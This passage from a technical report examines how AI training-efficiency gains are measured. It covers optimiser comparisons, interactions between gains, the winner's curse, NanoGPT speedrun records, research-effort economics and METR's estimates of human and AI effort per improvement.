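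Developers also choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this choice can bias the result in either direction. If the most skilled developers also use the most data, the equation counts improvements that came from skill as effects of data, and progress looks too slow. If skilled developers can beat their rivals with less data, progress looks too fast. In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate was 45% a year, but the equation gave 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

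Whitfill suspects that the published figure is too high. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho's team estimated about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The full correction is hard to believe, because progress at a ninth of the speed would turn a 22,000-fold gain into about 3-fold, less than the 7.9-fold that Gundlach's team found in models small enough to train and compare directly. Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his piece for Epoch AI.

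More data of the same kind has not yet settled whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from benchmark scores instead of loss, and its direct estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale. It could not analyse scale dependence because too few of its starting models spanned a wide range of compute. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the methods and compute themselves.

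### Retesting optimisers on larger models

Optimisers are the best public test of this kind for moderate gains, because several teams have tried the same few on models of different sizes. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat each layer's weights as a matrix and adjust them together.

Wen and colleagues measured the 1.4-fold lead over AdamW for the best of these methods on their smallest models, which had 130 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lead had shrunk to about 1.1-fold and no longer improved benchmark scores. The model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks, and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. For a model of fixed size, however, the advantage grew with the amount of training text.

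Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, reported a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a similar set-up but chose settings differently. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model, then adjusted its learning rate by a formula that keeps each update's effect on a layer's output about the same at any layer width. They also reduced weight decay in proportion to width.

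With the small model's settings unchanged, the speedup quickly vanished. Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 when it used a scaling rule that suits AdamW. A gain can therefore seem to fade with scale only because nobody has adjusted its settings correctly.

This is a possible but unproven explanation for the earlier result. Wen's team did adjust their settings with size, extrapolating from a fit to the best values found at twelve smaller scales. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so a poor prediction for Muon could have gone unnoticed. The teams also used different batch sizes, and Wen's trained on up to eight times as much text per parameter. Qiu's team checked the large models for all the optimisers and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay never helped. They have strong evidence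 that the gain *can* last to 1.4 billion parameters. Neither experiment reaches the size of a leading model, though the Chinese developer Moonshot has trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon.

Results are similar for longer training. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much training text as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as SOAP, and these ratios were steady across most training lengths. Another optimiser, ADANA, started behind both but caught up with Muon and became competitive with SOAP as training got longer, so a team that tested only short runs would have dropped it.

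The way researchers fit scaling curves can create false differences between optimisers. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) first fitted a separate five-parameter curve to each optimiser and got data exponents of 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon. These exponents seem to show that the optimisers' relative performance depends on scale. But when the researchers left out one run at a time and refitted the curves, the parameters shifted together, and very different combinations described the same runs almost equally well.

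They then gave all the optimisers the same exponents and allowed each only a constant saving in data and in model size. This simpler law more than halved the error in predicting the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, which suggests that optimiser gains don't change with scale, at least in this range. Gundlach's exponents are less prone to the problem because each curve behind them has only two free parameters, and the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer is large.

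Volkova and colleagues also found that Muon's saving depended on the rest of the recipe. Muon cut the data needed by a factor of 2.08 with one combination of model design and text collection, but by a factor of only 1.41 with another. A developer who multiplies gains from different experiments assumes that each gain stays the same when the rest of the recipe changes.

### Why separate gains don't multiply

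Log gains add up exactly only if each change helps by the same factor regardless of what else is in the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the product of the individual gains with the gain from making all the changes at once. For the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 but the measured gain was 7.9, about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale.

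For the refinements alone, multiplying the individual gains predicts a joint gain of 3.55. On a log scale, the joint gain of 1.33 from fitted curves is less than a quarter of that prediction, while the 2.7 from individual training runs is nearly four-fifths. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the gains from single changes also appear to come from individual runs. Using individual runs also lowers the gain over the LSTM from 7.9 to 5.9. The joint gain is smaller than predicted under both methods, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

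Changes can interact in two ways, and the error from adding their gains together depends on how the researcher measured them. Some changes duplicate each other. If two methods fix the same instability in training, the second adds little once the first is in place. Other changes need each other, as when a new optimiser works well only with a new form of normalisation. In the invented example below, training takes 100 units of compute with the old recipe and 50 with both changes.

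| | Changes that duplicate each other | Changes that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with either change alone | 60 | 90 |
| Cost with both | 50 | 50 |
| True joint gain | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Product of gains when each is added to the old recipe | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Product of gains when each is removed from the new recipe | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Gundlach's team measured the refinements by reverting parts of a modern recipe, and multiplying the separate gains gave too high a total. This fits the pattern for changes that depend on each other, which is also the team's explanation. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine, so a tester would overestimate the modern engine's contribution. Adam, for example, suits some designs better than others. It speeds up Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs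 used different optimisers.

Even the gains from data and recipes overlap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, and Patel and Han conclude that the two are mostly independent. But their separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, while the joint gain they report, 1.57-fold a year for six years, comes to about 15-fold. On a log scale, that is roughly 70% of the predicted gain, close to Gundlach's two-thirds. A sum can fit the combinations of data and recipes fairly well overall and still be wrong about the newest data with the newest recipe, which is the combination that matters most.

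A developer can avoid the problem by adding changes one at a time and measuring each against the current recipe. The gains must then multiply to the total. In the first column of the table, the first change cuts the cost from 100 to 60, a gain of 1.67, and the second cuts it from 60 to 50, a gain of 1.2, for a total gain of 2. The gain credited to each change depends on the order, so the second would have looked larger had it come first.

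### Lucky winners

Keeping only the changes that test well exaggerates their measured gains, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Measuring the changes in sequence does not remove this bias. It affects every change in a long series, so it does not average out.

The size of the error depends on how much the true gains vary compared with the noise. Suppose that the true gains of the ideas a team tries are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and that each measurement has an error of 1%. (With the noise assumed for the 1% example in the last section, that takes about nine training runs per version.) If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by

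0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

A change with a measured gain of 2% therefore has a true gain of about 0.4% on average. A team that collects 100 such changes and multiplies the measured gains will claim a 7.2-fold improvement, when the real one is about 1.5-fold, even if the changes don't interact. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the error and raises the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.5, but the claimed total would still be far too high.

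Retesting each winner with new seeds removes the bias, as long as the team reports only the second result. But small gains take many runs to confirm. At the same noise level, a gain of 0.4% would take about 460 runs per version.

### Testing the whole bundle

Testing all the changes together takes much less compute. The developer keeps an untouched copy of the old recipe and trains it alongside the new one to compare them. In the example, a hundred changes worth 0.4% each lower the loss by about 0.028, roughly 18 times the standard deviation between seeds, so a single run of each recipe would show the difference. The comparison also includes every interaction between the changes, and its result was not selected from a hundred others.

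Companies that run experiments on websites and apps use the same idea. They test each change on some of their users for a week or two, then release the winners to everyone. Some also keep a small random group, called a holdout, on the old version for months. Comparing the holdout with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the releases, which is often a useful check on the sum of the individual results.

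For an AI developer, the holdout is an old recipe instead of a group of people, and the developer can train it again at any size. Repeating the comparison at three or four sizes would also show whether the bundle's gain grows or shrinks with compute, which can't be established for one small step. If the total gain is disappointing, the developer can split the bundle in half and test each part to find the harmful changes. Before each comparison at a new size, the developer must retune the old recipe's settings for that size. Otherwise the old recipe becomes another weak baseline, and the bundle will look better than it is.

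## Testing a series of gains for a slowdown

Comparing two whole recipes gives the total gain from a hundred changes, but it can't show whether the later changes helped less than the earlier ones. To test that, a forecaster needs a dated series of gains, all measured against the same goal. AI companies don't publish such a series, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has produced one since May 2024.

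### The contest's rules and history

Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model until its loss on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, falls to 3.28. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss and counts as record 1. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's public code and log, allows changes to the model's design, the optimiser, the batch size and the code that runs on the chips, but not to the stream of training text. Because the final loss varies between runs, anyone who changes the learning method must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Changes that only make the code run faster are exempt.

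The log gives each record's date, time, contributors and a short description, usually with the training logs. Hardly any other public source shows dozens of small improvements to one training run in the order people made them. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out in its April 2026 study of the contest that the log leaves out the ideas that failed.

The record fell below 3 minutes in January 2025 and stayed close to 3 minutes until July. It then dropped by 20% in under three months, to 2.36 minutes on 4 October. METR counted 77 records by March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A second METR analysis, from July (METR, 2026), extends the series to April, with 82 records and a 33-fold speedup. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system built by Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34 seconds, 35 times faster than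 Karpathy's run.

### Preparing the data

Savings in seconds are a poor measure of a slowdown. Record 2 saved 13.6 minutes and record 41 saved 0.8 seconds, but training time can't fall below zero, so the savings in any long series must shrink eventually. Log gains avoid this problem. If *T*ₙ is the time of record *n*, its log gain is

*g*ₙ = ln(*T*ₙ₋₁ / *T*ₙ)

The log gain is ln(45/31.4), or 0.36, for record 2 and ln(2.358/2.345), or 0.0055, for record 41. For gains of a few per cent, the log gain is almost the same as the percentage.

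Before adding up these gains, an analyst has to remove the effect of changes in measurement. After record 21, the organisers changed what they timed and later moved to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. The time for the same recipe rose from 2.933 minutes to 3.014. That difference is about twice the gain from a typical later record, and overlooking it would make records 22, 23 and 24 all appear slower than record 21. The figures below use 3.014 minutes as the baseline for record 22.

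Timing also varies from one machine to another. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the next contestant's machine. The contestant's improved version took 86.22 seconds, which was still slower than the official record. The organisers therefore subtracted the 0.52-second saving from the old record and listed the new one as 85.58. The gain was 0.6%, less than the difference between the machines.

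Records 22 to 25 changed only the speed of the code, so nobody had to test their loss. A later check showed that the models were probably finishing at a loss of 3.281 instead of the target of 3.28. *Modded-NanoGPT* attributes this to the re-timing of record 21, which had also changed how one layer stored its numbers. At the scaling exponents used earlier to convert loss into compute, a difference of 0.001 in loss is equivalent to roughly 1% of the training run, and three of the four affected records gained less than that. The organisers let the records stand, and record 26 brought the loss back under the target.

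### Gains per record and per month

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, a 2025 test of whether AI agents can reproduce the contest's improvements, counts 21 records as of May 2025, which makes that month a convenient point to split the series. Those records cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3. The first is the baseline, so there were 20 improvements, with an average log gain of 0.137. The next 56 averaged 0.013, about a tenth as much.

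Returns per month fell by less, but the size of the fall depends on where the series is divided. If the first period ends in late May 2025, the gain drops threefold, from 0.23 a month to 0.077. But record 21 dates from 26 January, and ending the first period there moves four months with no records into the second, which makes the drop sixfold. Ending it in July, just before progress resumed, makes the drop little more than twofold. The records are almost the same in all three calculations, so an analyst should choose the periods before looking at the results, or show several.

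The monthly gain is more informative when split into the number of records and their average size. The last row of the table places record 77 in mid-March.

| Period | Records | Records per month | Average log gain per record | Log gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 – 26 January 2025 | 2–21 | 2.5 | 0.137 | 0.34 |
| 26 January – 12 July 2025 | 22–24 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 13 July – 24 October 2025 | 25–41 | 5.0 | 0.014 | 0.07 |
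| 24 October 2025 – March 2026 | 42–77 | 7.7 | 0.014 | 0.11 |

Progress per month sped up by about half between the last two periods, entirely because records came more often. The average gain per record was 1.4% in both periods. METR likewise found that the proportional gain per record had been steady since about record 19, with no record gaining more than 8%. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that set record 69, when the time to beat was 96.8 seconds. Using that time as an intermediate point gives a similar average gain before and after it, about 1.4% for records 42 to 68 and 1.3% for records 69 to 77.

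A moderate slowdown is still possible even though the gains look steady. The gains among records 22 to 41 have a standard deviation of about 0.01, nearly as large as their average of 0.0126. If the later gains vary as much, the 95% range for the change in the average gain between records 22 to 41 and records 42 to 77 is from a one-third fall to a one-half rise.

The number of records per month depends heavily on who takes part. According to METR, ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a hobbyist who came up with most of the improvements behind that drop, after six months of looking at language models outside work. One reader replied to the post that they had thought the contest was saturated, an understandable mistake given that nobody set a record between 26 January and 24 May 2025. But an equally long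 gap, between June and October 2024, came just before the fastest progress in the contest's history.

A forecaster needs gains per month to predict the record on a given date, but the prediction is only as reliable as the forecast of participation it depends on. Gains per record are steadier and more informative about the improvements themselves, but a record that took a weekend of work counts the same as one that took a month. Neither measure shows whether improvements are getting harder to find, because that requires measuring the effort spent on them.

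Between mid-March and June 2026, the record fell from about 86 seconds to 77, or roughly 0.04 a month, about a third of the winter's pace. This could be the start of a real slowdown, but three months of data deserves caution because it is shorter than either of the gaps that turned out not to signal one.

### Fitting curves and checking their forecasts

The next step is to fit curves that represent different kinds of slowdown. If every record has the same log gain *g*, a plot of ln *T* against the record number is a straight line:

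ln *T*ₙ = *a* − *g* · *n*

If the gains shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, the line is straight when the record number is on a logarithmic axis too. This is a power law:

ln *T*ₙ = *a* − *b* · ln *n*

The gain at record *n* is then about *b*/*n*, as in the earlier 2%/*n* series, which has no ceiling. A third possibility is that each gain is a fixed percentage smaller than the last, so the time approaches a floor.

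The last curve would have given a wrong forecast in September 2025. The average log gain was 0.183 for records 2 to 11 and 0.013 for records 22 to 31. A steady decline between those two groups means that each gain is about 12.5% smaller than the one before. At that rate, all the gains after record 31 would together cut the time only from 2.66 minutes to about 2.54. Contestants set record 31 on 10 September and beat that predicted limit 11 days later with record 35.

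For a fair test, the forecasts below use only the first 41 records. They start from the time of record 41 (141 seconds) and predict the time of record 77.

| Curve | Fitted to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain per record | All 41 records | 10 seconds |
| Constant gain per record | Records 22–41 | 90 seconds |
| Power law | All 41 records | 79 seconds |
| Power law | Records 12–41 | 98 seconds |
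| Constant gain per month | 26 January – 24 October 2025 | 123 seconds |
| Constant gain per month | 13 July – 24 October 2025 | 102 seconds |
| Actual time | | 86 seconds |

The forecast based on the recent average gain per record was the most accurate, with an error of 4%. It had an advantage over the monthly forecasts because it used the actual number of records still to come, which was 36. Both monthly forecasts underestimated progress because the number of records per month rose.

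The power law fitted to all 41 records missed by only 8%, so the test doesn't settle whether gains are constant or shrinking. The two curves also predict similar gains in the near future. At record 78, the power law predicts a gain of 0.012 and the constant-gain curve predicts 0.013. By record 150, the power law predicts a time of about 47 seconds and the constant-gain curve about 34, so it may take dozens more records to tell them apart.

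### Looking for a break

A series can also change abruptly, and one curve fitted across the change will describe neither part well. To look for a break, an analyst splits the series at each possible record, fits a separate line to each part and finds the split that reduces the squared errors most. Because the analyst picks the best of many splits, the test needs a stricter threshold. For lines with two parameters, the F-statistic, which compares the reduction in error with the error that remains, must exceed about 5.9 at the 5% level, instead of the usual 3 or so.

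One forum commenter posted the results of such a test on the speedrun, which placed the most significant break at record 12. With both axes logarithmic, the slope was −0.80 before the break and −0.53 after. The record table supports the second figure, since a line through records 12 to 41 has a slope of −0.54, or −0.57 after correction for the re-timing. At record 12, the time fell 30%, from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, when a contestant switched to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for computing attention (the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones).

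The position of the break is less certain than the test suggests. The method assumes that errors at neighbouring points are independent, but each record starts from the one before, so a single large gain shifts every later point. Testing the individual gains avoids this problem. The average gain changes most when the series is split after record 12, mainly because record 12 was one of the three largest gains in the contest. The *geometric mean*, which gives less weight to a few very large gains, changes most when the split comes after record 20, falling from about 11% to about 1%. METR puts the bend in its own curve, which plots speed against estimated human effort, near record 19.

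All these methods find that gains shrank sharply somewhere between November 2024 and January 2025, but they don't show that gains kept shrinking. The posted analysis describes a stable, shallower power law after the break, which would make each later gain smaller than the last. However, the line fitted from record 12 onwards predicted 98 seconds for record 77, and contestants got down to 86 seconds.

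### Why the early gains were larger

METR's April study offers an explanation for the break. One researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified each of the 77 records by the source of its main idea. *Imported* ideas came directly from a paper or software library, *adapted* ones changed existing work substantially, and *invented* ones originated in the contest. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total speedup, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. Imported ideas accounted for just over half of the gain on a log scale.

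Most of the first 20 records used imported or adapted methods, as contestants updated a 2019 model design with published research. Only one of the 20, the optimiser Muon, was an invention, compared with about a third of the later records. The steep early gains therefore came largely from catching up. A company whose training recipe already includes the best published methods has no such catching up to do, so the later records are probably a better guide to its small improvements.

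Muon alone cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, about half of the log gain from all the inventions. The remaining 19 or so inventions must have averaged a little over 1% each, about the same as other late records. Original ideas did not bring back the large early gains, but their gains were not noticeably smaller than those from the borrowed ideas submitted alongside them.

METR also graded how difficult each idea was. *Shallow* changes, such as tuning a setting or upgrading a library, and *moderate* ones, which take some expertise to adapt, together produced a 21-fold speedup out of the 31-fold total. FlexAttention counts as shallow because contestants only had to adopt it, although building it took sophisticated work by other people. One person judged each idea's difficulty and origin, and a new idea can look obvious once its code is public.

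### From the contest to an annual rate

Forecasters usually want a yearly rate of improvement, but the speedrun's rate depends heavily on the start date. From May 2024 to March 2026, the contest's speed improved about 6.7-fold a year. The rate is 1.9-fold a year when measured from January 2025, and about 3-fold when measured from July 2025.

Gundlach's estimate of about 1.6-fold a year uses a longer period and a different unit. He counted training operations, which fell almost in proportion to training time, and spread the whole gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019. That period makes sense for measuring general progress in training small models, because many of the ideas imported into the contest predate it. But the estimate is a poor measure of how fast contestants found the small steps of 2025 and 2026.

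His estimate also fits poorly with one of his comparisons. At 1.6-fold a year, methods should have improved 6.8-fold between 2019 and 2023, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier imply only 2.85-fold. He suspects that some speedrun methods don't carry over to larger models, that contestants have tuned their code too closely to the contest, and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

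Wider definitions of progress give faster rates. Gundlach roughly estimates that counting better training data and better use of it would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Karpathy's figure of 2.5-fold a year, quoted by Willison, also includes cheaper hardware. The speedrun holds both hardware and data fixed.

### Gains that the contest misses or distorts

The rules exclude some large improvements. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.992 minutes, a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer. That gain of about 7% was more than five times the gain from a typical later record, but it didn't count because the rules fix the tokens. Contestants also have no reason to look for methods that help only larger models, which were the main source of progress in the reconstruction of 2012 to 2023.

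As the runs get shorter, fixed start-up tasks such as loading data take up a larger share of the time. According to the post on the 20% fall, faster loading saved about 1.5 seconds. That would have been 0.06% of Karpathy's 45-minute run, but it was about 1% of the record at the time and would be 2% of the record in June 2026. Some recent gains per record may therefore look steady only because the run is so short. Such gains would be worth almost nothing to a company whose training runs last months. For this reason, Gundlach recommends that future comparisons measure training operations and sample efficiency (how little text a model needs to reach the target) instead of time.

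Contestants have also spent more than two years trying to reach the same loss on the same 10.5 million tokens of test text. Some of the changes they kept may help only on that text or with a model of that size. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, accepts that some of its methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. He gives the example of logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's output scores can be. Lowering that limit from 30 to 15 produced record 18, with a log gain of 0.049.

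Finally, a record is one submission and may contain several improvements. Record 20 combined five changes by six people for a log gain of 0.049, or about 1% per change, which is no more than a typical record gained a year later. A shift from bundled to separate submissions seems to explain little of the fall in gains per record, though. The log lists roughly 38 changes in records 2 to 21 and 33 in records 22 to 41. Between these two groups, the average log gain per listed change fell ninefold, from about 0.072 to 0.008, while the average gain per record fell elevenfold.

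Bundling was much more extreme in the contest's second track, for a model with 350 million parameters. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the improved recipe from the smaller model and cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. That 12-fold gain is a single record in the track's log.

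## Counting the effort behind each gain

The speedrun's average gain stayed at 1.4% per record through late 2025 and early 2026, but contestants may have needed more and more work to achieve it. The contest's log doesn't include the hours spent on each record, so a forecaster has to estimate them.

### Steady progress on rising effort

Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared growth in US productivity with growth in research, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the same figures. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) rose by an average of 1.41% a year, while research input rose by 5.15% a year. Over that period, productivity grew about 2.5-fold and research nearly 30-fold. A chart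 of productivity alone would not show that each unit of research was producing a much smaller percentage gain than before.

Bloom's team found the same pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. The usual explanation is that researchers pick the easiest improvements first and can make each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and data, as Chinchilla did.

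### The research production function

Most work on the question uses a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = θ · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers at one moment. Doubling their number multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate from the same effort is divided by 2^β.

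For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, *E*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort must equal λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 1, effort must double each time efficiency doubles. Bloom's team estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the US economy, which means research effort must grow nearly ninefold each time productivity doubles.

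If λ and β are both 1, *r* is also 1, and each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount to efficiency. In the table, efficiency starts at 1 and each unit of effort adds 1.

| Year | Effort, doubling yearly | Efficiency | Yearly factor | Effort, flat | Efficiency | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 |

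If effort stays flat, progress slows but never stops, much like the earlier 2%/*n* series. Efficiency grows by only 10% in the tenth year, and the total gain is 11-fold, compared with 1,024-fold for the growing team. An outsider who saw only the growing team's efficiency figures would notice no slowdown, even though the percentage gain per unit of effort halves every year.

When β is positive, a team of fixed size makes slower percentage progress as efficiency rises, whatever the value of *r*. An *r* above 1 therefore doesn't mean that improvements are getting easier to find.

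### Estimates for AI and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software. For four of them, they had little more than a published doubling time for efficiency, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later applied a similar method to language models, counting papers rather than people. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, except the one for the chess engine Stockfish.

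| Software | Measure of effort | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
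| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |

Stockfish is the best guide to a long run of small changes, because its developers update it often and publish both its strength and the number of tests they run. In the fitted model, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31% (λ = 0.39), and each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 28% (β = 0.48).

Stockfish also shows that a quick estimate of *r* can be far off. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. This shortcut works only when both series have settled into steady growth. Stockfish's had not, and its efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted a small neural network to judge positions.

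If effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, the data cannot separate the effect of more research from a trend that would have happened anyway. US research and productivity moved together so closely that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. At the 5% level, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity. They could reject it for Stockfish (*p* = 0.004), though they could not rule out that promising results had attracted the extra testing.

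For language models, the estimate of *r* depends on how effort is measured. Besides counting papers, Ho and Whitfill measured effort by OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers. Both measures omit relevant research. The count of language papers excludes ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision, and OpenAI's inputs exclude academic research. Academic research probably grew more slowly than those inputs, so including it would raise *r*.

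*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets an *r* of 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The efficiency figure matters as much as the effort figure. If effort still triples, *r* would be 0.37 with the 1.5-fold yearly efficiency gain that the paper cites for small-scale training, and 2.1 with Ho's tenfold yearly gain for the whole process. Public data therefore can't settle whether *r* for language models is above or below 1.

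### Whether computing power limits the search

All these estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly along with staff. If AI systems make research labour cheap while the supply of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily labour and computing can replace each other by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during that period, so if companies can easily swap one for the other, they should have shifted strongly towards computing. The strength of that shift is the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that labour can largely stand in for computing, and a value of 0 means that adding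 more of either is useless without more of the other.

The simplest model gave an elasticity of 2.58. A second model, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Both models use the same 27 yearly observations. The price of a single calculation fell relative to wages, but the price of an experiment close to the size of a leading model rose faster than wages.

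The data don't show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, which would mean it used nine times as much for research as for training. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if it were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

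Ho and Whitfill show that if computing accounts for two thirds of research effort and stops growing, only the remaining third responds to cheaper labour. The effective *r* is then a third of the estimate, so even the 1.9 estimated for language models falls to about 0.6.

Even if computing is a real bottleneck, software progress might still speed up a lot before reaching the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and computing are moderately hard to substitute, with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. If labour and computing have equal weight, the exact ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

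The main argument against a bottleneck is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out. Whether this helps depends on what the developer needs to test. If the experiment trains a model to a fixed standard, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run. Eight H100s can now complete 35 times as many speedrun attempts in a day as they could with Karpathy's original code. If the experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the next leading model, the developer uses the saved compute to train a bigger model, and the number of experiments stays the same.

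When gains are small, progress is limited partly by the difficulty of telling them from noise. If gains halve, each one takes about four times as many runs to confirm, and the developer needs twice as many of them to make the same progress, so the computing needed per unit of confirmed progress rises about eightfold. Careful work, such as pairing seeds or testing many changes as a bundle, can reduce the computing needed. Labour can therefore replace some computing even for small gains, but someone still has to run the final comparison at full size.

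### What one per cent costs in the speedrun

Experiments in the speedrun cost little, and human time is the scarce input. In its July analysis, METR estimated how much human time each improvement took, to help measure an AI agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the money below that budget and less above it.

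To estimate the human effort behind each gain, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which had gained 9.8% in total and taken about 142 hours, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. It also asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low by more than a third for the six records that METR could check, so METR scaled up all of its estimates. This gave about 16 hours of work for each further 1% since record 19. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

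The effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If λ and β were both 1, it would have doubled over that range. METR interprets this to mean that β was close to 0, so ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find, though it doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Both contestants said the effort might look flat because their tools and intuition were improving about as fast as the remaining ideas were getting scarcer.

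This is the most direct public evidence on effort per small step, and it is weak. The model used to estimate the hours had access to the finished code but few of the failed attempts, which took up most of the contestants' time. Its estimate was about 7 hours for one record whose contributor remembered spending 40. Another 500 or so hours of thinking and discussion, which one contestant described across 18 records, would add about 28 hours per record and roughly double the effort behind his gains.

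The estimate of β also depends on the period it covers. Before record 19, a 1% gain cost about $200, because contestants were mostly importing methods that other researchers had already paid to develop. Over the whole contest, the cost of a 1% gain rose about twelvefold, so a β fitted to all the records would be well above 0.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and asked them to improve on record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips at once and test its ideas as often as it liked. After the runs, METR retested every apparent improvement at least 40 times. Those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

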